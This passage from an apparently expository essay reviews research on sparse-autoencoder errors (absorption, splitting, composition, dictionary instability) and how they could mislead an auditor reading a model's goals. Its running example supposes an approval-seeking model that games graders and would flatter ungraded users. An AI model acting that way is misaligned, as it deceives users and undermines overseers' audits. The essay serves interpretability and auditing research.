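A fixed strength of 1 is unrealistic, so the researchers also let the parent's strength vary. The child's latent then can't always add the right amount of the parent's direction. On an input where both features had strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22. It fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and it was off when the parent's strength was 0.75. These figures are consistent with the child's latent always adding about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent's latent making up any shortfall. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. The parent's latent may still fire, but its strength is no longer a good measure of how strongly the parent is present.

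Partial absorption also appeared when the nesting was imperfect. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was there too. Absorption now has a cost, because the child's latent adds some of the parent's direction even when the parent is absent. In the family of SAEs from the proof, the squared error on those inputs is δ². Setting this cost against the saving in sparsity, the loss is lowest at

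$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\,P_{\text{both}}}{2\,P_{\text{child only}}},$$

or at δ = 1 if the formula gives a larger number. Here λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. If the child occurs with the parent 19 times as often as without it, a weight of 0.03 gives a δ of about 0.29 and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.95. Within this family, absorption increases gradually as the penalty grows or as the two features coincide more reliably. Concepts that are only strongly correlated are therefore at risk as well as strictly nested ones.

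*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the absorption paper, found in further toy experiments that the number of latents matters too. In one, an SAE had eight latents for four independent features, each present on 20 percent of inputs. Of the four spare latents, two died, one duplicated another latent, and one came to represent two of the features together. On the roughly 4 percent of inputs that contained both features, this combined latent fired and their separate latents stayed off. Till had predicted such gaps, which can occur even when the features are unrelated.

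A language model probably has more features than an SAE has latents, and a shortage of latents causes different errors from absorption. *Broken Latents* tested the extreme case by training an SAE with a single latent on a parent feature, two child features and an unrelated feature. The latent learned the parent mixed with part of both children. This is closer to feature hedging than to absorption. In hedging, a latent includes part of a correlated feature because the dictionary is too narrow to separate the two. This mixing makes the parent's latent respond more when a child is present, whereas absorption makes it respond less.

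In another test, an SAE had only five latents for twenty features. When a feature it would otherwise have ignored became the parent of two features it represented, the latents for both children took in part of the parent's direction. This SAE was *tied*, meaning that its encoder and decoder used the same directions. Absorption depends on the encoder subtracting a direction that the decoder doesn't. Tying rules out that mismatch, and it had prevented absorption in toy models with enough latents. Toy experiments aren't proofs, but similar problems had also appeared in tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters.

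### Whether training gets stuck

Comparing the losses of two finished SAEs does not show which one training will reach, since training proceeds by small steps and can stop short of the best solution. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study absorption by examining where training can stop. They describe an SAE by which features switch on each latent, then look for *partial minima*, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss as long as the same features switch on the same latents. Training might stall at such a point even though a better solution exists.

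Their simplest example has two features at right angles and two latents. One latent fires for both features and adds half of each direction, while the other never fires. The total loss is 1. It would be 0 if each feature had its own latent, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower it.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption with a "dog" latent that should fire for four breeds. In the faulty arrangement, it fires for golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds, and a separate latent fires for border collies. They prove that if an SAE can have a latent covering all of a parent's children, it can also have one that covers all but one, with a separate latent for the child left out. The proof scales down the encoder of the "dog" latent and adjusts the threshold until the breed that activates it most weakly no longer switches it on. It then adds a latent aligned with that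 breed. If training behaved like this construction, the exceptions would tend to be a category's less typical members, but the paper doesn't test this.

This theorem shows only that the faulty arrangement is possible. To argue that training can get stuck in it, the paper relies on a more general theorem. Under that theorem, any achievable arrangement has a partial minimum with a loss above zero if each feature switches on exactly one latent and some latent covers several features. In the faulty arrangement, the "dog" latent still covers three breeds, so the general theorem would apply.

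The proof of the general theorem shows only that changing the length of a latent's encoder direction doesn't lower the loss. It doesn't rule out lowering the loss by turning the direction. Turning doesn't help in the two-feature example because both features carry equal weight in the loss. If one carried twice the weight of the other, turning the latent toward the heavier one would lower the loss. The argument therefore works for children of equal weight at right angles, but it doesn't cover every hierarchy.

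The analysis also assumes that features are so rare that two seldom occur together, and its main loss has no sparsity penalty. It therefore leaves out the co-occurrence of parent and child that drives absorption in the toy models. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say where training will end up, but their work makes it plausible that training could get stuck at a solution where a general latent has an exception. The sparsity argument is more worrying, because it implies that better training on the same loss could make absorption more complete.

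### The word "short" in Gemma 2

The clearest case in a real language model comes from Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They examined the activations at the new word with a layer 3 SAE that had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59.

Latent 6510 in this SAE looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though a linear probe classifies that token correctly and the model can output its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

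Latent 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Someone who looked only at the similarity could easily dismiss latent 1085.

The researchers ran two ablations to test whether the model relies on this contribution. They first set each latent to zero in turn. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. They then removed the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it again. This time the ablation had no significant effect, so the original drop came from the latent's "starts with S" component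 rather than the rest of what it represents about "short".

This is good evidence that the model uses the "starts with S" direction on this token and that latent 6510 misses it. It is weaker evidence that the model has a single general feature for the letter, because the probe might be adding up separate features, as with the coloured shapes. If Gemma stores the first letter of each word separately, latent 1085 may match the model better than latent 6510 does. In either case, the label "starts with S" would mislead someone who used latent 6510 to tell when the model has this information.

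Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for a word's true first letter and setting the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. Edits using the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9 often produced the new letter, but the effect on individual words varied widely around the average. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this kind of failure, since turning off a letter latent does nothing on a word where it was already off, but the researchers did not test whether it caused these failures.

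### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate* to measure how common such cases are. For each letter, they first used k-sparse probes to find its main latents, including any that result from ordinary splitting, so a division between upper-case and lower-case L, for example, doesn't count as absorption. They then collected the tokens on which all the main latents were off but the linear probe gave the right letter, taking a random sample of 200 if there were more.

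On each of these tokens, they used a fast approximation to ablation to find the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer. They counted the token as absorbed if this latent's cosine similarity with the probe exceeded 0.025 and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

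The researchers chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity between 0.05 and 0.15. The researchers expected any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any threshold for the lead in effect size between 0.5 and 3.0, to work about equally well. The similarity condition is lenient, because two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02 in absolute value. The test therefore relies mostly on the ablation. Shi and colleagues observe that the study doesn't estimate how often the test detects absorption where there is none.

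Because the measure relies on ablation, it also only works in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, the model's attention mechanism copies the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer. After that, changing the activations at the word has little effect on the answer. Absorption may well continue in later layers, but this test can't detect it.

The measure probably undercounts absorption in the earlier layers. If two latents share the "starts with S" direction, neither may have a large enough lead to qualify. If the main latent still fires weakly, as in partial absorption, the measure excludes the token. Varying strengths produced this partial form in the toy model, so the measure could miss many cases.

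Even so, the researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35. At that rate, a single other latent fires in place of the general one on roughly a third of the tokens whose first letter the probe identifies. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in SAEs trained on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs for the Llama model.

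Both trends fit the toy model. Absorption requires a latent for the child, and a wider dictionary has room for more latents devoted to single words. A lower L0 makes each activation that absorption saves more valuable. Absorption and splitting together help explain why the sparser SAEs had letter latents with high precision and low recall.

### A broader measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, revised the measure to include absorption that is partial or shared among several latents, which the original had missed. Manual inspection had shown that most absorption in some SAEs was of these kinds. The revised measure drops the ablation and instead uses how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. It therefore works at every layer, but it no longer checks whether the model uses what the latent adds.

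Let *M* be the total amount of the probe's direction that the main latents add, and *A* the total from the absorbing latents. When the probe is right and the main latents supply less of its direction than the activation vector contains, the score for that token is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A+M}.$$

For example, suppose the activation vector contains 10 units of the "starts with S" direction, and the main latent adds 4 while other latents add 5. The score is 5/9, or about 0.56, whereas the original measure would record no absorption because the main latent is on. If the main latent is off, as on a token like "short", and other latents supply the direction, the token scores 1. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

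The revised measure may overcount absorption because its published settings include every latent outside the main group that adds any positive amount of the probe's direction. With dozens of latents active on a token, small accidental overlaps could add up. Their total would probably grow with the number of active latents (L0), yet Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. Accidental overlap is therefore unlikely to explain that trend, though it could still inflate the scores. The two measures count different things, so their absolute values aren't comparable.

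Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In their main results, for Gemma, absorption got clearly worse with width in every type except Matryoshka SAEs, where it got only slightly worse. Matryoshka SAEs consist of nested dictionaries of increasing size that are trained together. They used the same amount of training text at every width, so the comparison doesn't show whether the wider SAEs would have improved with longer training. The patterns differed substantially in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling less clearly.

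By contrast, two more common measures of quality improved as dictionaries became wider. The reconstructions generally preserved more of the language model's performance, and another model could better predict from a latent's label which passages would activate it. Someone choosing an SAE by these scores would tend to pick a wide dictionary, whose general latents are more likely to have exceptions. The label test is unlikely to reveal those exceptions. For each latent, it uses four passages on which the latent fires and ten random ones, and a random passage seldom contains one of the few words on which the latent wrongly stays off.

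## What the three artifacts do to a reading of a combined goal

No published study appears to have measured splitting, absorption or composition in the representation of a goal. This section therefore uses hypothetical frequencies to illustrate how each error would affect a reading of the approval-seeking model. The illustration assumes that the model has separate features for approval and for graders, which a real auditor would have to establish.

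### One goal that looks like several

Suppose the model does five kinds of work (code, essays, translations, summaries and mathematics) and its approval feature is active in all of them. A narrow dictionary might have a single approval latent, while a wider one might have five, for code that passes review, essays that earn praise, and so on. An auditor who labelled all five correctly would report five modest goals. Together, these would suggest a conscientious worker, but they would give no reason to expect the same behaviour in a sixth kind of work. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises the same concern about the split punctuation latent, since the missing general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour.

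An auditor who examined only coding tasks would make a different mistake, concluding that the goal is just about code. Only the code-review latent would fire, and setting it to zero would change the model's behaviour on code alone. Code is a real part of the goal, but if the five kinds of work were equally common, it would account for a fifth of the cases.

Splitting does little harm if the auditor can group the resulting latents. Researchers who trace a model's computations already sort latents with similar roles into groups called supernodes, usually by hand. *ADAG* (2026) describes a way to automate this by comparing latents on both what activates them and how they affect the output. The second comparison matters because latents with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. For example, a latent for approval the model tries to win and one for approval it tries to avoid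 might both fire on praise, but they belong in different groups. Grouping also depends on the examples. If they are all coding tasks, the essay latent never fires, so no clustering method can add it to the group.

### An approval latent that misses the graders

Now suppose that approval is present on 25 percent of inputs, and that 5 percent of inputs involve a high score from a grader, which always counts as approval. These are the frequencies from the toy model in which absorption was complete. The dictionary has a latent for approval and another for high scores from graders, and the second has absorbed the approval direction. An auditor who tested the approval latent would get these results:

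| Test of the approval latent | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs on which it fires | All involve approval |
| Random inputs that involve approval | It fires on 80% |
| Inputs with a high score from a grader | It fires on none |
| Setting it to zero during graded work | The model's behaviour stays the same |

The first two results look reassuring because they give an F1 score of 0.89, higher than the 0.81 of Gemma's "starts with S" latent. An auditor who checked ten random approval cases would typically see two misses and would have about an 11 percent chance of seeing none.

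The audit uses graded work, where the approval latent is always off. The auditor would see a latent about graders and scores, and might reasonably conclude that the model tracks how graders assess it. That reading leaves out the approval the model is trying to get.

Ablation, normally the stronger test, would make the mistake worse. Setting the approval latent to zero changes nothing because it is already at zero, so approval seems to play no part in the behaviour. Setting the other latent to zero removes both directions, and the auditor attributes the resulting change in behaviour to graders alone. In the experiment on the word "short", Chanin and colleagues avoided this confusion by removing only the general direction from the specific latent, but this required a probe for the general concept. They warn that absorption matters most when a latent has to track a behaviour completely, and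 give deception as an example.

A careful reader might still recover the goal from the second latent, since a high score from a grader is a kind of approval. Absorption is harmless when the specific latent's label makes the general concept this obvious. The absorption would be much harder to notice if the label were something like "grading rubric", which doesn't suggest approval.

This second case may be more realistic. "Approval" and "grader" are not nested, because graders also reject work and other people also approve of it. The simplest toy model of absorption requires nesting, but absorption in trained SAEs apparently doesn't. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found 7,067 latents that had taken over a first-letter direction from the letter's main latent. None was simply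 a narrower version of the latent it replaced, and about half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the letter. One latent that took over 306 tokens from an "s" latent responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including in "isStatic".

By analogy, a general grading latent could carry the approval direction on graded work even though it also fires on rejections. The auditor might also have to look for more than one such latent. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues found roughly 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

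### A latent for the whole combination

In the third case, one latent fires whenever a grader approves of the model's work, and the dictionary has no separate latent for approval or for graders. Two goals would explain this latent equally well. The model's goal might be approval from anyone, with graders as the audience in every task the auditor examined, or it might be approval from graders only. During graded work, both goals would activate the same latent and lead to the same actions.

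The two goals would lead to different behavior if the developers deployed the model as an assistant whose conversations nobody grades. A model that wants approval from anyone would start to flatter its users, but one that wants only a grader's approval would have no reason to unless it suspected that someone was grading the conversation. The remedies differ too, since removing the graders would take away only the second model's incentive.

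Experiments on the composed latent can't show which goal the model has. The latent's decoder direction contains both concepts, so strengthening or removing the latent changes both together. To separate them, the auditor needs a direction for at least one of the concepts from another source.

A composed latent can, however, show who approves of whom, which separate latents for "approval" and "grader" don't. It does so if it fires when a grader approves and stays off when someone approves of a grader. Composition is harmless if the model itself has a single feature for approval from graders, or if the audience will never change.

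A dictionary that represents combinations may also miss the rare ones. Suppose that the model meets four audiences (users, graders, developers and outside auditors) and does the same five kinds of work. Nine latents could cover the audiences and kinds of work separately, while a dictionary of pairs would need 20. If the audiences account for 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the approval cases, and the kinds of work independently account for 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, every audience and every kind of work occurs in at least 5 percent of cases. But four of the 20 pairs each occur in less than 1 percent, and three of those four involve outside auditors. If the dictionary has no latents for these pairs, a reader could wrongly conclude that the model is not interested in what outside auditors think.

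Combinations that never occur in an SAE's training data are harder still. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on artificial data with known concepts. In the simplest version, the training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test data paired the first with the third. The SAEs failed to reconstruct the new pair, although both concepts had appeared in training.

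To find the cause, the researchers ran larger experiments with up to 10,000 concepts and replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse description of each input separately. When this method used the true directions, a classifier using its output was right about 97 percent of the time on new combinations. With the directions an SAE had learned, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, so the main fault was in the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so the size of this effect in language models is unknown. The effect could matter to an auditor because a goal is most concerning when it carries over to situations that training did not cover.

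### How the errors add up

An auditor reading a combined goal from a list of latents needs all of the goal's parts. The approval-seeking goal has at least three: approval, graders and the model's own work. If the latent for each part fires on 80 percent of the relevant inputs, and the misses are independent, all three fire together on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the inputs where the goal is active. For a goal with five parts, the figure is about 33 percent.

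If the misses were independent, they would not be a serious obstacle, because an auditor could look at many inputs. With a 51 percent chance per input that all three latents appear together, the chance that they never do so in ten inputs is less than one in a thousand.

However, absorption and composition don't produce independent misses. Both errors tend to occur where concepts coincide, which is also where a combined goal is active. In the absorption example, suppose the "grader" latent also has a recall of 80 percent. If the misses were independent, "approval" and "grader" would fire together on 64 percent of the inputs with a high score from a grader. In fact they never do, and looking at more such inputs doesn't help.

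A latent's overall recall gives little protection against this. Let *r* be its recall over all cases of a concept, and let *s* be the share of those cases in which the concept occurs as part of the combination. The recall within the combination can be as low as

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1-r}{s}\right).$$

If the latent's overall recall is 80 percent and the combination makes up half of the cases, the latent must catch at least 60 percent of the combined cases. If the combination makes up a fifth of the cases, as in the absorption example, the latent could miss every combined case. Even with a recall of 95 percent, it could miss every instance of a combination that accounts for one case in twenty. Approval from graders is probably only a small part of all the approval in general text, so recall measured on such text would be weak evidence of how well the latent detects approval from graders.

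The link between the misses can also help the auditor. When absorption or composition removes a part from the list, another latent fires in its place, and a good label for that latent might name the whole combination. The auditor's actual chance of success with a real goal could therefore be much lower or much higher than 51 percent, depending on whether the replacement latents have informative labels.

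### Tests on combined concepts

The closest published tests use phrases, spelling patterns and requests for harmful help. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether latents for a noun stay active when adjectives come before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". The paper uses 200 series of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding as many as five adjectives, and compares the latents active on the noun. Typically, between 20 and 60 percent of the latents that fired on the bare noun were off in the longer phrase, and the share rose with each adjective. But in artificial data, sufficiently wide SAEs largely kept the latents for both concepts when the two occurred together.

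Absorption could explain part of this loss, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it explains most of it. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same trends. In the model's middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer. For those latents, about 80 percent of the encoder's outputs on the noun itself were close to zero, and few were strongly negative. Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that the latents' directions had faded rather than been suppressed. But this pattern doesn't rule out absorption, because in the toy model of complete absorption, the parent's and child's contributions to the parent's encoder cancel to exactly zero.

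The 20 to 60 percent also doesn't measure lost meaning, because some latents may respond to a noun directly after "a" and should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words. The latents that switched off had slightly less reliable labels than those that stayed on, so an auditor might not have relied on them anyway. Still, the result shows that an auditor can't assume the list of latents for a combination contains the lists for its parts.

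Zhang and colleagues tested combinations more directly in their 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that matched two conditions at once, such as a token that starts with a given letter and also has a capital first letter. They counted an F1 score above 0.7 as a match:

| Combination | Cases tested | Best single latent matches | Overlap of the two concepts' latents matches |
|---|---|---|---|
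| First letter and second letter | 11,484 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| First letter and a leading space or capital | 1,872 | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Leading space and capital | 36 | 0% | 36% |
| Word list (such as weekdays) and a leading space or capital | 972 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The low figures for single latents are evidence against the simplest version of the composition problem, in which the dictionary has a neat latent for each combination a person might name. But combining the latents for each part did not work well either. For a first letter combined with a space or capital, the quality of the overlap depended almost entirely on the weaker of the two latents. An auditor with an excellent "grader" latent and a poor "approval" latent should therefore expect a poor reading of the combination.

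The same study also started from the latents, examining 120 pairs that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 37 pairs, a short written rule accurately described the tokens on which both latents fired. A language model judged the shared meaning to be the obvious combination of the two latents in only 14 of those 37. In seven others, it found nothing in common between the latents, yet their overlap was a clear concept. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs of arranging and sorting overlapped on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". So if latents for "approval" and "grader" fire together, the model isn't necessarily representing approval from a grader. However, these experiments used single tokens without context, so they are better evidence about word forms and meanings than about anything like a goal.

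A third test is more relevant to an audit. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Harmful intent depends on both the content of a request and what the user wants done with it. For instance, a request to count the words in a dangerous text has harmful content but no harmful intent. The researchers trained detectors on some *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) and tested the detectors on others.

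No single latent could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new examples of the same kind. It did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, while a linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect on both. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

These results could mean that the dictionary has split the concept of harmful intent among many latents, or that the model has no single feature for it and the probe works by adding up many others. Smith and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information, and regrouping its latents could not have recovered it. In their pure forms, splitting, absorption and composition would not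 cause this loss, because they only change which latents carry the information and leave the reconstruction accurate.

Templeton and colleagues also found individual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet with labels that sound like goals, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. They said only that these latents were plausibly useful for safety, and thought that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits, or connected steps of computation, that the latents take part in.

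### Checks that could expose the errors

A simple first check is to use dictionaries of several widths, as Leask and colleagues recommend for interpretability work in general. If a narrow dictionary shows "approval" on graded work and a wide one shows only "high score from a grader", the auditor has reason to suspect absorption or composition. The narrow dictionary can't serve as the standard, because it may lack some concepts. When Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some made the reconstruction worse by repeating information already there, but others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed. A missing "grader" latent in a narrow dictionary might therefore mean only that the dictionary was too small to include one.

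Another check is to compare decoder directions, which requires no labelled examples. Suppose that the parts have directions at right angles and contribute equally. The cosine similarities would then be as follows:

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A composed latent and either of its two parts | 0.71 |
| A composed latent and any of its three parts | 0.58 |
| Two latents for approval of different kinds of work | 0.50 |
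| The average of five such latents and the approval direction | 0.91 |

Given the last figure, an auditor who has found all five pieces of a split concept can average them to get a good approximation of the general direction, because the approval parts add up and the other parts mostly don't. The second figure is below the similarity threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used to identify related latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries, so that threshold would miss a latent composed equally of approval, graders and the model's own work. Their threshold of 0.4 for Gemma would catch it.

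Decoder similarity is a weak test for absorption in practice, because an absorbing latent can make up for low similarity by firing strongly, as the "short" latent did. An auditor therefore has to multiply each latent's similarity by how strongly it fires to see how much of a direction it contributes. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between encoder and decoder in their toy model might also help reveal absorption, but caution that such mismatches may have other causes.

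The most direct check is to train a linear probe for approval and use it, as the first-letter studies did, to find the inputs that the approval latent misses. Ordinary probes are a reasonable standard here because *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes built from SAE latents did not consistently beat simpler baselines in difficult conditions.

But a miss doesn't prove absorption. Zhang and colleagues found that only 19 percent of the tokens missed by a letter's main latent met their test for it. Many of the others were Indonesian verbs whose first letter the model represented only weakly.

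The choice of training examples matters as much for a probe as for an SAE. If every example of approval involves a grader, the probe can score well by detecting graders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found this failure in artificial data, where linear probes that worked on familiar combinations could fail badly on new ones. The auditor should therefore vary the parts separately. Three yes-or-no questions (whether someone approves, whether that person is a grader, and whether the work is the model's own) give eight kinds of example. An overall average can hide an approval latent that never fires for graders, but measuring each latent's recall in every group where its concept is present would reveal it.

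The same examples allow a better ablation. The auditor can remove the approval direction from the activations, whichever latents carry it, rather than setting one latent to zero, and see whether the model's behaviour on graded work changes. The auditor can then test whether the model's goal is approval in general or only approval from graders by giving it an audience that it believes will never grade it.

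However, if the approval latent is off throughout the graded tasks, someone reading the list of active latents may see no reason to train a probe for approval.

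## The view that no dictionary contains the right parts

On the most pessimistic view of SAEs, a model's activations don't divide into a single correct set of parts that training could find. An auditor who suspects that a dictionary has merged or hidden the parts of a goal would then have no better dictionary to look for. There would be several ways to divide the approval-seeking goal into parts, and a low training loss would not show which to trust.

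Leask and colleagues call the correct set of features, if there is one, a set of *canonical units*. Such a set would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). An auditor relies on all three properties. If the set isn't unique, another dictionary could give a different account of the same goal. If it isn't complete, a unit such as "grader" might be missing. If it isn't atomic, a unit such as "approval from graders" might hide the parts that determine how far the goal extends.

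Some hopes for interpretability depend on researchers being able to list a model's features and check whether they are safe. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questioned whether features are the right parts to list. Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving a personal view. He considered the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions in activation space, well supported. The strong form, which he questioned, is that such directions, each with a specific function, are the basic units of all of a model's mechanisms. If only the weak form is true, a list of features could be accurate and still leave out the mechanism behind a goal. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong.

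### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with *SAE stitching*, moving latents from one dictionary to another and measuring the effect on the reconstruction. Latents can be moved this way because each one contributes separately to an SAE's output. The researchers used their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries, the smallest of which has 768 latents, with each successive dictionary twice as wide as the last.

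Leask and colleagues call a transferred latent a *novel latent* if it lowers the smaller dictionary's error by adding missing information. A *reconstruction latent* raises the error by repeating information the dictionary already has, so it has to replace its counterparts there.

Testing every combination would take far too long, so the researchers classified latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They treated a latent as novel if its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose this threshold after plotting similarity against the effect on the error. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarities form a continuous range, so the line between new and repeated information is partly a matter of choice.

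Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding these 657 to the smallest dictionary lowered its error by almost 10 percent. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent fired than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the dictionary that contained the latent.

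Reconstruction latents were harder to transfer because one latent can resemble several in the other dictionary. The researchers linked every pair with a similarity above 0.7 and swapped all the latents in each connected group together. They gradually turned the smallest dictionary into the next larger one by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, and they repeated this up to 12,288 latents. The swaps lowered the average number of active latents, as expected if larger dictionaries describe much of the same information with narrower latents.

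Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. A large enough dictionary might be complete, but the error was still falling at the largest widths, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. Extra width also gives the SAE more room for combinations such as "blue square", so a more complete dictionary may be less atomic.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether the latents of a wide dictionary are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each latent's direction as a sum of a few *meta-latents*. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four per latent on average.

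The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents including science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. The first-letter meta-latents suggest absorption. Like the latent for "short" in Gemma, the Einstein and rugby latents seem to carry the direction for their own first letter.

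The researchers tested the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asking which of five latents they fitted. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, against 20 percent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents. "Scientist", "famous" and "Germany" are enough to pick out Einstein when the other options are punctuation and place names, but they would not distinguish him from Max Planck.

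The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary are therefore at least partly combinations of latents already in a narrow one.

However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest might be noise from training, or general concepts that a small meta-SAE could not represent. It might also include something specific to Einstein that no sum of general concepts captures, in which case the Einstein latent isn't merely a combination. Similarly, if a latent for a goal such as approval from graders split into "approval", "grader" and an unexplained remainder, the remainder might contain the relation between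 the two, such as who approves of whom.

Shi and colleagues add that the experiment used only decoder weights. It did not test whether the meta-latents predict when the "Einstein" latent fires, or whether changing them affects GPT-2's output. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so its meta-latents might be combinations too. Researchers could train a third SAE to divide them further, but the method doesn't specify when to stop.

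### Training the same dictionary twice

If SAEs found a unique set of parts, training one twice on the same activations should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

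Two SAEs trained on a layer of the small model Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, including the first two, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 58 percent chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1 percent would have gone unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

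The unmatched latents often had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of about 0.10, fired on short fragments inside longer words. An auditor who had trained only the second SAE could have missed the first latent's concept, with no sign that anything was absent.

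Larger dictionaries overlapped less, although longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat its latents as a universal list of the features a model uses.

Two SAEs can both reconstruct a model's activations well and still have different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens was only modestly worse than the reference at preserving the model's predictions, but just 2 percent of its latents passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, the reconstruction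 was very close to the reference's, but only 29 percent of the latents matched.

### Comparing whole dictionaries

One-to-one matching can exaggerate disagreement between dictionaries. If one dictionary has a single latent for approval and another has two, only one of the two can be matched to it, even if both together represent the same thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another.

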